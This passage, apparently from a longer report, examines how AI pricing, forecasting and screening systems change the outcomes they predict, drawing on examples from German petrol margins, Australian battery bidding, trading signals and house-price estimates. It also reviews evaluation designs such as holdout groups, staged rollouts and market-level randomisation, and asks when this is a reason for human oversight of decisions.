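A trial at one of two competing stations would probably have found no change in margins, but adoption by both raised margins by roughly a third. This is a problem for the accuracy argument's second premise, that the AI's advantage persists at scale, although here wider use made the software more profitable. It is a bigger problem for the third premise, that predicting better means deciding better, because drivers paid for the stations' higher margins. Returning the decision to people might not help drivers much, however, because earlier studies had found a similar rise in margins when people coordinated petrol prices.

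By early 2026, German fuel stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day. Since 1 April 2026, a law has allowed them to raise prices only once a day, at noon, and to cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared margins in the two weeks before and after the change. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, while diesel margins showed no clear change. The law may have made cutting prices riskier, because a station that cuts its price in the afternoon can't raise it again until noon the next day. Stations can also still match each other's cuts immediately, which seems to discourage undercutting.

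This evidence is much weaker than the study of adoption. The law applied to every station at once, so there was no comparison group. It also took effect a month after the Iran war began and sent fuel prices up sharply. Jung and colleagues subtracted wholesale costs from prices, but margins can also move when wholesale costs change quickly. The increase was largest at first and then faded, so it may have been partly temporary.

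### Batteries that share bidding software

The petrol study lacked data on which software each station used, but in Australia's electricity market many large batteries can be linked to their software supplier. The batteries charge when power is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, typically in the evening as solar output falls. Their owners offer power at up to ten prices, and the market sets a new price every five minutes. Software usually prepares the offers because the work is too fast and complicated for people to do well. Two systems, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose supplier is known.

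In the models of shared hiring algorithms, firms can lose by making the same errors, even without coordinating. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, tested whether shared software can also lead competitors to protect one another's profits. When a battery sells more power, the market price falls and every other seller earns less. An owner who cares only about its own profit should ignore that loss.

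For each battery, Eschenbaum estimated how much its stored energy would be worth if the owner kept it for later. He then took capacity the battery had offered at a high price, repriced it at the going price, and recalculated the market's result. Suppose the change would have earned the owner an extra $500 but cost competing batteries with the same software $800. An owner who ignored the competitors' loss would make the change, but one who cared about it as much as their own gain would not, because the combined result would be a $300 loss. Eschenbaum estimated a number λ for how much those competitors' profits count in a battery's offers, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as the battery's own profits), and found that it was close to 1.

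This happened only when one supplier's software ran about 30% to 70% of the battery capacity offered near the going price. Below 30%, the test could have detected the effect but did not. Above 70%, a single owner usually held most of the capacity, which left too few competitors for the test.

Battery operators might also hold back power because of costs that the data don't show, or because they all face the same conditions. Eschenbaum tested the second explanation by replacing the competitors that shared a software supplier with similar groups of batteries that used other software. None of 500 such groups explained the offers as well as the original competitors did. He also calculated that hidden costs would have to be implausibly large to produce the result. The effect came from offers revised within 15 minutes of the sale, when price forecasts were accurate, so hindsight in the calculations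 doesn't seem to explain it either.

The harm was small. Eschenbaum estimates that it cost consumers about $5.5 million a year, with a typical price effect of $1.28 per megawatt-hour in affected periods. This assumes that nobody else would have changed their offers. The cost could grow as owners install more batteries. Almost all of these batteries already used such software, so he couldn't compare the market before and after adoption or say how people would have bid without the software. The test also doesn't show whether anybody designed the software to behave this way.

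A reform in July 2025 provides a cleaner before-and-after comparison. The market operator began to publish how much energy the batteries in each region had stored. Firms then timed sales from their batteries better, asking higher prices when stored energy was scarce and lower prices when it was plentiful. But offers from batteries with the same software also moved together more closely. Better information can therefore improve each firm's decisions while making competitors that share a software supplier act more alike. In the freight simulation, by contrast, information about spare capacity spread demand out and left shippers better off.

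### Trading signals that weaken as more people use them

Pricing software became more profitable as its use spread, but trading signals usually become less profitable. If investors know that some fact about a company tends to come before a rise in its share price, they buy early. Their buying raises the price, so the later rise is smaller than predicted and there is less to gain.

McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 variables that academic papers had found to predict stock returns. Compared with the years covered by the original studies, returns from trading on these variables were 26% lower in the later years before publication and 58% lower after publication.

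The middle period helps separate the effect of luck from the effect of investors trading on the research. A researcher who tries many possible predictors will find some that worked only by luck, and these will do worse on new data whether or not anyone trades on them. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop as the most that luck could explain, and attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who had read the research. Returns also stayed higher for strategies that relied on shares that were risky or hard to trade, which would make it costly for those investors to trade the advantage away. Returns fell further for predictors with higher original returns, but that would also be true of lucky findings.

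Markets were also changing over time, which complicates this explanation. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that the year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how much strategies weakened, and that the decline was five percentage points larger for each later year. This could mean that investors copied new research more quickly, or that later researchers tested more ideas and published more that had worked by luck. The other important factors in that analysis pointed to luck. Trading rules found by mechanically searching old data, with no published paper behind them, also appear to weaken by about as much. The 32 points therefore probably overstate the effect of publication.

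Language models may be starting a similar process. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) used GPT-4 to classify news headlines about 4,123 American companies as good, bad or neutral for their share prices. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended, so that data couldn't have included the outcomes. On about 90% of days, GPT-4's classifications predicted the direction of the market's first reaction. That reaction came too fast to trade on, but prices often kept moving the same way for another day or two. A strategy that bought after good news and sold after bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs.

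The strategy became less profitable over time. The table shows its annualized Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. The standard errors are rough and assume that each day's return is independent of the others.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
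| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.6 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang propose that prices absorbed news faster as more investors used language models, though they call the evidence only suggestive. The timing fits poorly, because more than half of the fall from 6.54 to 1.22 had already happened by 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November that year. The first figure covers only three months, and the total fall is only about twice its standard error. Some of the decline could be chance or a change in market conditions, though the later part could still reflect adoption.

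If adoption does have this effect, GPT-4 might read headlines as well as before while traders earn less from its judgements. A firm that replaced its analysts because of the 2021 results would then make less than it expected, but its analysts would have found it harder to make money too. Other investors could benefit, because share prices would reflect news sooner. The effect would also be self-limiting, since traders have little reason to act on a signal once the gain no longer covers their costs. That may be partly why McLean and Pontiff's predictors didn't lose all their returns after publication.

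### Application letters that say less about the applicant

Writing a cover letter for a particular job used to take time and some skill, so employers could learn something about an applicant from a good one. The economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert find that employers learn less from these letters when AI can write them.

Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak applicants want similar jobs. Without AI, 60 of the strong applicants and 20 of the weak ones write a well-tailored letter, so 75% of the tailored letters come from strong applicants. With AI, 90 applicants in each group send one, and the share falls to 50%. A screening model trained on the old applications would still favour tailored letters, although they no longer distinguish the two groups. This could happen even if the model was perfectly accurate on the old applications and the applicants' abilities had not changed.

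This weakens the second premise of the accuracy argument for any system that relies on letters, but a recruiter who relies on them has the same problem. The recruiter could switch to an interview or a work sample, and so could a company that uses a model, if it notices the change. That may take some time, because the company has to hire people and see how they perform before it can tell that the letters no longer predict who will do well.

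Here too, the effect of adopting AI is hard to separate from the reasons people adopt it. Applicants who use AI may be less confident writers or may be applying for more jobs, so comparing users with non-users would mix the tool's effect with differences between the two groups. Comparing the whole market before and after AI became available avoids that problem, but the result would also reflect any other change in who was applying and which jobs employers were offering.

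### Published estimates of house prices

Zillow, an American property website, publishes estimates of home values. Sellers can use them to set asking prices, and buyers can use them to decide what to offer. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* cites a 2020 study by Malik for the claim that the estimates directly affect sale prices. If they do, an estimate that is too high could raise the sale price toward the estimate, making the error look smaller.

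Whether the error lasts depends on how far it moves the price. Suppose a home would sell for $400,000 if nobody had seen an estimate, but the website values it at $420,000. If the sale price moves a fraction α of the way towards the estimate, it is

$400,000 + α × $20,000

With α = 0.25, the home sells for $405,000. The website's estimate seems to have been off by $15,000, but its real error was $20,000. If the website then uses the sale price as its next estimate, the next buyer pays $401,250, and the error quickly disappears. With α = 0.9, the error would still be about $7,000 after ten such rounds. It would last forever only if α were 1, meaning buyers and sellers followed the estimate completely.

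So estimates can influence prices and still correct themselves, as long as people also use other information, such as a visit to the house. The correction would be slower if people judged a home mainly by the sale prices of nearby homes, because those prices could contain the same error. A human valuer's mistake can anchor a price in the same way, but it usually affects one sale, while an error in a website's formula could push up prices across a neighbourhood.

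The influence of published estimates on sale prices can also make a replacement formula look more accurate in testing than it will be in use. If a website trains the new formula on sales made under the old estimates, and the two formulas differ by $20,000 for each home, publishing the new estimates would shift sale prices by $5,000 when α, the share of a change in the estimate that carries over to the price, is 0.25. A test on the old records wouldn't reveal this shift. For squared error in general, the added error is α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. A small update is therefore fairly safe, but a very different formula could perform noticeably worse than its accuracy on past sales suggests.

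Estimating α from sales records is difficult. Homes with high estimates sell for more mostly because they are larger or in better areas, and the formula uses those same facts. If the formula always gives the same estimate to homes with the same recorded features, there are no two such homes with different estimates to compare, and more records of the same kind wouldn't provide any.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proves that observation can separate the two effects under some conditions. One is that the predictions include some randomness, so similar homes get different estimates by chance. Another is that the formula is more complicated than the real relationship between a home's features and its price, which also produces differences that the features can't explain. Predictions that come in steps can also help. If a website rounded its estimates to the nearest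 $10,000, two nearly identical homes could get estimates $10,000 apart, just as similar Wisconsin students could fall on either side of the cut-off for a high-risk label.

All of these approaches need a record of the prediction as well as the features and the outcome. A register that lists only each home's characteristics and sale price leaves out the prediction the website showed buyers and sellers at the time.

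## Ways to measure performance when deployment changes the outcome

A record of past predictions can help show how much they changed individual outcomes. But a court or bank that is thinking of handing its decisions to an AI system needs to know how average outcomes would differ if the system decided every case instead of none. Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, call this kind of difference the *global treatment effect*:

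average outcome if the system decides for everyone − average outcome if it decides for no one

Where people now make the decisions, the second term is the average outcome under their decisions. The outcome can be whatever the institution cares about, such as missed court dates. It can also be the size of the prediction errors, which would test the accuracy argument's second premise, that the AI's advantage persists at scale.

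Accuracy on historical records doesn't measure the first term because those records were made before the system was in use. A small trial comes closer, but it takes place while most decisions are still made the old way.

### A trial that gives the wrong answer

Suppose the main road into a city always takes 40 minutes, and a side road takes 20 minutes plus 0.4 minutes for every 1% of drivers who take it. Everyone takes the main road until a navigation app starts sending its users down the side road.

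| Drivers using the app | Time on the side road | Saving for app users | Average time for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.4 min | 19.6 min | 39.8 min |
| 25% | 30 min | 10 min | 37.5 min |
| 50% | 40 min | 0 | 40 min |
| 100% | 60 min | −20 min | 60 min |

A trial of the app on 1% of drivers finds a saving of 19.6 minutes, which is correct for those drivers. If half of drivers used the app, the saving would be zero, and if everyone used it, each driver would lose 20 minutes.

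A bigger trial doesn't necessarily help. If a random half of drivers got the app, the two groups would have the same travel times, and the researchers might conclude that the app makes no difference. This comparison misses the delay that app users cause for everyone. Munro and colleagues separate the *direct effect* of a treatment on the person who gets it from its *indirect effect* on everyone else. With 100 drivers split evenly between the roads, one more app user saves no time but delays 50 others by 0.4 minutes each, or 20 minutes in total.

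The answer also depends on what the system would do at full scale. If everyone used an app that sent only a quarter of them down the side road, the average journey would fall to 37.5 minutes, the lowest possible.

*Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) describes the same problem using the example of a college tuition subsidy. As more people graduate, graduates' wage advantage shrinks and college becomes less attractive, but a trial on a few students would not measure this effect. In a setting James Heckman and colleagues studied in 1998, ignoring it put the estimates off by an order of magnitude.

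The usual way of scaling up a trial can produce impossible results. As *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (2022) explains, researchers divide each group's total by that group's share of the participants, then subtract the control figure from the treated figure. Suppose 200 people are competing for 100 jobs, and half of them get advice from an AI system. The advised half get 60 jobs and the others get 40. Scaling up gives an estimate of 120 jobs if everyone gets advice and 80 if no one does, a gain of 40, even though there are only 100 jobs.

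Staff time can run out in the same way. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but not in a larger trial. The charity running it had few staff, so patients waited longer for help when more of them took part at once.

### Predicting the outcome of each possible decision

One alternative to a trial is to build a model that predicts what would happen under each decision. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, argue for this using a well-known case of a model for pneumonia patients. The model learned from patient records that those with asthma were less likely to die, which was true only because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma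 home.

Suppose an asthmatic patient has a 5% risk of dying if admitted and a 20% risk if sent home, while another patient's risks are 8% and 10%. A model trained on past outcomes would give the asthmatic patient a score close to 5%, because doctors had admitted nearly everyone like her, and would rank her as the safer of the two. A model that estimated both risks for each patient would show that admission would reduce her risk more.

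Such forecasts can also change a policy debate. In earlier work with Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that the people at highest risk of staying unemployed had been less likely to get the most effective training, although they stood to gain the most from it. An ordinary forecast would show their high risk but not that training could reduce it. Zezulka and Genin estimated that giving these people priority for training would narrow the gap between men's and women's job prospects without increasing long-term unemployment overall.

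This method needs past cases in which similar people got different decisions, and the reasons for those decisions have to be in the data. If doctors hardly ever sent asthmatic patients home, the 20% figure would be mostly guesswork. The method also estimates effects for one person at a time. A model's predictions of how training would help each worker could be correct individually but wrong if all the workers trained and then competed for the same jobs.

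### When past records are enough

Records of past predictions can sometimes replace an experiment, but not easily if the predictions came from a fixed rule, as with the house-price estimates. Suppose a borrower's debt is x, the lender's score is s, and later missed payments are

y = 2x + 0.5s

If the lender always sets s = 2x, then y = 3x in every past case. An analyst could conclude that the score has no effect (y = 3x) or that the outcome depends only on the score (y = 1.5s), and both explanations would fit the records perfectly. If the lender changed its rule to s = x, the first explanation would predict 3x and the second 1.5x, but the actual outcome would be 2.5x.

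*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proves that this problem affects any deterministic rule unless the analyst can assume something further about how the outcome arises. The three conditions that can help with house prices apply here too:

- **The predictions include some randomness.** Two borrowers with the same debt then get different scores, and the difference in their missed payments reveals the 0.5. This works only for scores that the old rule had some chance of giving to that kind of borrower.
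- **The rule is more complicated than the relationship it predicts.** If the lender sets s = 2x + x², the records show y = 3x + 0.5x². An analyst who knows that debt itself has a straight-line effect can attribute the curve to the score and work out that its effect is 0.5. The records can't confirm that the analyst is right about the straight line.
- **The predictions come in steps.** A comparison at the boundary between two score bands, like the one in the Wisconsin study, measures the effect only for people close to it. To apply the result to others, the analyst has to assume that the effects of the score and of the borrower's features simply add together.

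In simulations based on census data, a small amount of randomness was enough. When none of the conditions held, a model that used the old predictions as an input did worse on new data than one without them. The paper therefore recommends changing a deployed model gradually, so its new predictions stay close to those already recorded.

Randomisation can harm borrowers, since a random credit score could mean a random interest rate. The paper says regulation prevents lenders from doing this, although the Mexican bank did randomise its card rates.

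Even when one of the conditions holds, these results assume that a person's outcome depends only on the prediction made about them. According to the paper, changing one person's prediction can have a different effect from deploying a new model on everybody. Records from a city where 1% of drivers used the app could show how a forecast affects one driver's journey, but not the 20-minute loss at full adoption.

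### Randomising cases and whole markets

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly decided whether a judge would see each defendant's risk score. They assigned cases for 30 months from 2017 and followed defendants for two years. According to Liu and colleagues, showing judges the score made little difference to their decisions overall or to defendants' later conduct.

A trial like this measures the effect of showing a judge one more score while the rest of the court system stays as it is. It can miss part of that effect, because a judge who sees scores in half of her cases may start to think differently about the other half. Liu and colleagues also warn that people may pay more attention to a tool during a trial than in everyday work, which would make the tool look more useful than it is.

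In a marketplace, researchers can estimate some of the missing indirect effect by also making small random changes to buyers' and sellers' fees. Their reactions show how supply and demand respond to prices, which lets researchers estimate how prices would move if more people used the system. Munro and colleagues show that this works in a large market where people affect one another only through prices.

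However, the direct and indirect effects together only approximate the effect of full adoption. In the traffic example, a trial at 50% that measured both effects would correctly estimate a loss of 20 minutes. The same trial at 1% would estimate a saving of 19.2 minutes, because it would measure the congestion one extra driver adds to an almost empty road.

The calculation is easier when a central body allocates places by known rules, as in some school systems. *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (2025) shows that researchers can estimate the effect of treating everyone in such systems, even if each family's choices affect every other family. For example, they can use the allocation rules to work out how the cut-offs for popular schools would change if all families received better information about schools.

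The most direct method is to randomly assign whole regions or markets to use the system or go without it. If everyone in ten cities got the navigation app and nobody in ten others did, the comparison would show the 20-minute loss. Researchers could also vary the share of users between cities to find out at what share the benefits disappear.

This requires markets that are mostly separate from one another. Munro and colleagues point out that a highly connected market may have no good dividing lines, and that randomising groups reduces statistical power. If a trial has k groups of m people, and outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, it provides about as much information as

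km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 20 cities, 10,000 drivers in each and a correlation of only 0.01, the 200,000 drivers are worth about 1,980. Adding more drivers from the same cities could never raise this above 2,000.

### Staged rollouts

Institutions often introduce a system gradually for practical reasons. If they choose the order at random, they can use the places still waiting as a comparison group and measure how the effect changes as adoption spreads. In the traffic example, the saving would be 19.6 minutes at 1% adoption and 16 minutes at 10%. A straight line through those two points correctly predicts no saving at 50% and a loss of 20 minutes at 100%.

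In real markets, effects may not grow in proportion to adoption. Among the German petrol stations, margins rose only where every competitor had adopted the software, so a rollout to one station per postcode would not have shown the rise. A rollout to whole postcodes could have shown it, but only if each stage lasted longer than the year or so that margins took to start rising.

In June 2011, Kentucky introduced a law statewide, rather than in stages, that required judges to give more weight to risk scores. Liu and colleagues report that Albright compared decisions before and after the change and found that judges became more lenient, but white defendants benefited more than Black defendants at the same risk level. Because every court changed at once, it is harder to separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes at the time. If the state had introduced the rule in randomly chosen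 counties first, researchers could have compared them with the counties still without it.

### Holdout groups

An institution that already uses a system can exempt a random group of people from it. Liley and colleagues suggested this for medical scores, and *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) works out how large the group should be. Its main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. The score helps doctors decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. Doctors would treat women in the holdout group according to best practice without calculating a score, and the hospital would train the next version on these women's records.

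Patients who got a score but no treatment can't replace this group. Doctors often left them untreated because their scores were low, so they don't represent everyone else.

A new score trained on a small holdout group is inaccurate, but a large group leaves many people without the benefit of the current score. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and holds out n of them to train a new score. Going without a score causes each held-out patient one unit of harm, and the new score causes each of the other patients 4/n units. The total harm is about 846 units with 50 patients held out, 396 with 200, and 1,036 with 1,000.

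Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that in their more general model, where risks also drift over time, the total cost for N patients need only grow in proportion to N^(2/3). Eight times as many patients would mean four times the total cost, or half as much per patient. If a hospital instead used a score that stayed biased, the cost per patient would not shrink as the population grew. Holdouts are therefore best suited to large health systems and widely used scores.

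A holdout group also shows how the system affects people when nearly everyone else is subject to it. If 99% of drivers used the app, the side road would take 59.6 minutes, and the 1% kept off the app would still take 40. Comparing the two groups would show a loss of 19.6 minutes, close to the true loss of 20, whereas the app appeared to save 19.6 minutes in the 1% trial.

A holdout group works so well here because the main road takes 40 minutes however many people use it. If people were competing for a fixed number of jobs, a holdout group would be misleading, because those without the AI's advice would do worse than those with it even if the advice did nothing for total employment.

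### Monitoring a system in use

Hospitals also need to notice when a model's accuracy declines, and AUC is a poor guide because it can rise when a model does harm. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of monitoring a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. Clinicians could give a patient a follow-up appointment after five days or discharge the patient without one.

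Checking the forecasts for patients without follow-up against the readmission rate among those who got none can be misleading, because clinicians will have given appointments to many of the patients they were most worried about. One correction is to give more weight to the patients who were less likely to go without follow-up. If one in five patients of a certain kind goes without it, each patient who does counts five times.

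When a hospital assigns follow-up at random with known probabilities, it knows these weights. Otherwise it has to estimate them from clinicians' past decisions, and the estimate is reliable only if the records include everything relevant that influenced those decisions. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of receiving each treatment. A more accurate model makes this condition harder to meet, because clinicians who trust it may treat all high-risk patients the same way.

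Feng and colleagues simulated twelve situations in which patients' risks suddenly changed. Monitoring without any correction detected the change fastest when risk changed for everyone, but was among the slowest methods in some other cases. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients who got follow-up, because more patients got follow-up under randomisation. It slowed detection when the change affected patients without follow-up.

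Of the methods that corrected for treatment, the one that consistently worked best looked for groups of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme. It did about as well with ordinary records as with randomised data, so Feng and colleagues consider it a reasonable choice without randomisation. It still depends on the records including the reasons for clinicians' decisions.

Feng and colleagues left combining the two kinds of data to later work. Liu and colleagues note that statistical methods for this exist. Combining the data is attractive because ordinary records are plentiful and randomised ones are more trustworthy. A hospital could, for example, monitor all its patients, randomise follow-up for a small number whose need for it is uncertain, and check whether the two sets of results agree. That would help it judge the model's forecasts, but finding out whether using the model improves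 patients' health would require another kind of comparison.

### Testing AI agents in simulated markets

A simulation can test a system under competition and changing behaviour before anyone deploys it. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluating AI agents this way. In its demonstration, seven language models competed to answer factual questions from ten simulated users. In each round, five users asked a question, mostly choosing models that had answered them correctly before. Six models were available for the first 100 rounds, and the seventh joined them for another 100.

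A model's share of the questions depended heavily on when it joined. Qwen3, which scored highest on an ordinary test of the same questions, received 36% of the questions in the second 100 rounds when it joined late and 58% when it had been there from the start. The same seven models were available in those rounds both times. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 had almost identical test scores but received 21% and 14% of the questions in the first half of one simulation.

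With only ten users, some of these differences could be due to chance. The users also cared only about correct answers, whereas real customers care about price and speed too. The researchers acknowledge that results can depend on choices such as the number of users, how many act at once and how long the simulation runs. They suggest checking simulated rankings against real market shares, and slowing one model to see whether it loses users as expected.

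Those checks would help, but a simulation could reproduce today's market shares and still be wrong about how people would react to a system that nobody has used yet. The researchers in Kenya made this kind of error when they predicted how much damage gaming would do. A simulated market is probably most useful for finding problems to look for in a trial, which would still be needed to measure the size of the effect.

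### Ethics, slow effects and universal adoption

Withholding a useful system from some people may be unethical. This objection is weaker before a trial, when nobody knows whether the system helps, and where there isn't enough help for everyone. Liu and colleagues mention an American programme for unemployed people that had limited places and chose randomly between people at the margin of eligibility. This also created a comparison group.

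Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be less ethical than using a holdout group, because a holdout limits the harm to its own members, while a score retrained on distorted records can mislead doctors about every patient. This is a good argument about total harm, but it doesn't establish whether it is fair to ask a particular woman to give up a useful score for future patients. The case for a holdout is much easier to make when the likely harm is small and researchers have agreed in advance when they would stop.

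Some effects also take longer than most trials last. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which advice guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. But an institution may replace an AI model several times in six years, so the result could apply to a system it no longer uses. Keeping the same comparison regions through successive versions would measure the long-term effect of relying on such systems, though not the effect of any one version.

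Once every institution has adopted a system, evaluators may have nothing to compare it with, because even the differences between lenient and strict judges may have disappeared. Regulators could withdraw the system from randomly chosen places, but its effects on people's records would remain. The comparison would then measure the effect of stopping, which could differ from the effect of never having started. Institutions may also be unwilling to stop, as the hospitals that relied on Epic's sepsis alerts were.

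## Whether the problem is a reason to keep people in the decisions

Performativity weakens the accuracy argument, because the AI's lead on past cases may shrink or disappear once decisions follow its predictions. It takes a separate argument to show that performativity is also a reason for human oversight, which means that people can review, change or stop the system's decisions. If a bank can't trust its estimate of a model's future accuracy, it doesn't follow that its loan officers would do better.

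A defender of oversight therefore has to name something people contribute when a system changes the outcomes it predicts, and show that the institution couldn't get it more cheaply another way.

### What varied decisions reveal

People disagree, and their disagreements are useful evidence. The New York bail study relied on differences between lenient and strict judges, which would disappear if one system decided every case.

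However, an institution can create variation on purpose. The lender in the earlier example had a model that kept rejecting 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid. If the lender had approved ten of the rejected applicants at random, all ten would have repaid. If the true repayment rate in that group had been only 70%, the chance of ten repayments out of ten would have been below 3%, so ten loans would have been good evidence that the model was too strict. Variation between human decision-makers is harder to interpret, because a lenient judge may also differ from a strict one in other ways, such as the conditions she sets for release.

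A harder objection is that institutions may refuse to randomise. Few courts would want to defend releasing people at random. Chance also affects defendants when judges differ, since the outcome can depend on who hears the case, but this attracts less attention because nobody planned it.

A field experiment in college admissions randomised in a less troubling way, because no applicant's score came from a model known to be worse. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, trained two models on the same kinds of information, one using a single year of applications and the other using two. For each of 19,545 applications to a selective American university, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The models were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on that cycle's early applicants, but 73%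 of the applicants in the experiment fell in a different tenth of the ranking depending on which model scored them.

An automated system could choose between models in the same way, which would vary its decisions wherever the models disagreed. The institution would learn nothing about applicants whom both models rejected, but human variation leaves a similar gap wherever all the judges agree. The need for variation is therefore mainly a reason to experiment. It supports keeping people only where the institution can't or won't randomise, which may be true of many courts.

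### Independent judgement and shared scores

People who judge separately make different mistakes, which limits the damage from any one mistake. Several AI systems could provide the same protection if their errors differed enough. People who all see the same score are no longer judging separately, which is a more immediate problem for defenders of oversight.

Suppose two loan officers each estimate an applicant's risk by giving weight w to a shared score and 1 − w to their own judgement. If the score and the officers make independent errors of the same average size, the correlation between the officers' final errors is

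w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

If the score is only as accurate as the officers, the correlation between two officers' errors is 0.1 when they give the score a quarter of the weight, 0.5 when they give it half, and 0.84 when they give it 70%. Officers who give it a quarter of the weight therefore stay mostly independent and still get three-quarters of the possible reduction in squared error. A more accurate score deserves more weight, so officers who use it well are less independent. If its average squared error is a quarter of theirs, the most accurate officers will give it 80% of the weight, and the correlation between their errors will be 0.8.

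The admissions officers don't seem to have followed the models' scores closely. Where the two models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The true effect could also be larger, since the 95% confidence interval extends to about 1.1 points, more than a quarter of the admission rate in this group. The two scores usually differed by only one or two tenths of the ranking, so the experiment mainly tested small changes in score.

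Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers had largely ignored the scores or had used them while discounting small differences. They caution that the result doesn't show that officers were overseeing the models. If the officers ignored the scores, the university kept their independent judgement and the models' errors couldn't spread through their decisions, but it gained little from the models.

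An institution can avoid part of this conflict by asking people to record their own judgement before they see the score. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting a risk score to people predicting defendants' conduct or loan defaults. Asking people for a prediction before showing them the score, then letting them revise it, gave the best results in both tasks. The institution would also have a record of these first judgements, which it could use to check whether they were diverging from the scores over time.

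### Noticing that a score no longer fits

Some of the best field evidence that people can catch a system's mistakes comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its child-welfare hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The score estimated a child's risk of later being removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Some scores were wrong because the system had read zeros in place of real values from the county's records.

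*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Staff clearly used the tool. Before they had the scores, they investigated 58% of the cases that belonged in its highest-risk group, and afterwards they investigated 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. But they investigated only 57% of the cases that the tool had wrongly placed in that group, compared with 66% of all the cases it had placed there.

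They did even better when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

This is a success for oversight, although staff still investigated most of the families whom the tool had wrongly flagged. It gives less reason to think that staff would catch errors caused by performativity. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have calculated from correct data. Staff could look up that data themselves, and they had also heard the call. If people's behaviour had changed so that the same records now indicated a different level of risk, the tool would have been wrong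 even without a software fault, and looking up the records wouldn't have revealed the error.

People with no extra information do much worse. Green and Chen recruited 1,156 people online to predict whether released defendants would be arrested again or miss court, and 732 to predict loan defaults. Participants couldn't reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own, and they didn't rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. On the defendant task they averaged 0.768 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the algorithm scored 0.803. Answering 30% for every defendant would have scored about 0.78. The participants were laypeople who saw only the facts the algorithm used, plus each defendant's race and gender, so experienced staff might well do better. Still, telling participants the true outcome after every prediction didn't reliably improve their accuracy.

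Individual outcomes reveal changes in risk slowly. Suppose 10% of borrowers with a certain score used to default, and 12% now do because some have learned to game the score. A loan officer with 200 such borrowers a year would expect 24 defaults instead of 20, but chance alone typically moves the number by about four. A bank with 20,000 such borrowers would expect about 2,400 defaults instead of 2,000, and chance typically moves that total by only about 40. The change would be obvious in the bank's records, but the officer could hardly detect it. Reading individual files wouldn't help, because borrowers who have learned to look safe have the same kind of file as borrowers who are safe.

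Effects across a market can be even harder to see. A manager who checked the German petrol software's prices one at a time would probably have found each a sensible response to a nearby competitor. Researchers found the rise in margins only by comparing many stations over several years.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *real-time oversight*, in which someone corrects single outputs, from *systemic oversight*, in which people study a system's results over many cases and decide whether to retrain or redesign it. A radiologist who corrects one patient's report is doing real-time oversight. Performativity mostly calls for systemic oversight. Staff who deal with the public can still learn things that no database contains, as when a customer mentions an app that places phone calls to improve his credit score. An institution needs some way to collect such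 reports, but staff can provide them without approving every decision.

### Oversight that people can't carry out

Many laws and policies nevertheless rely on people to check individual decisions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that people could do what these policies expected. A nominal reviewer can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions, judges often make worse decisions when they override risk scores, and explanations can make people trust a recommendation even when it is wrong. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study as evidence to the contrary.

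The reviewer's job seems difficult partly because an institution adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to identify the algorithm's errors. Staff who predict less accurately can still catch errors if they have different information, as the hotline staff did. A policy therefore has to specify what the reviewer will know that the algorithm doesn't.

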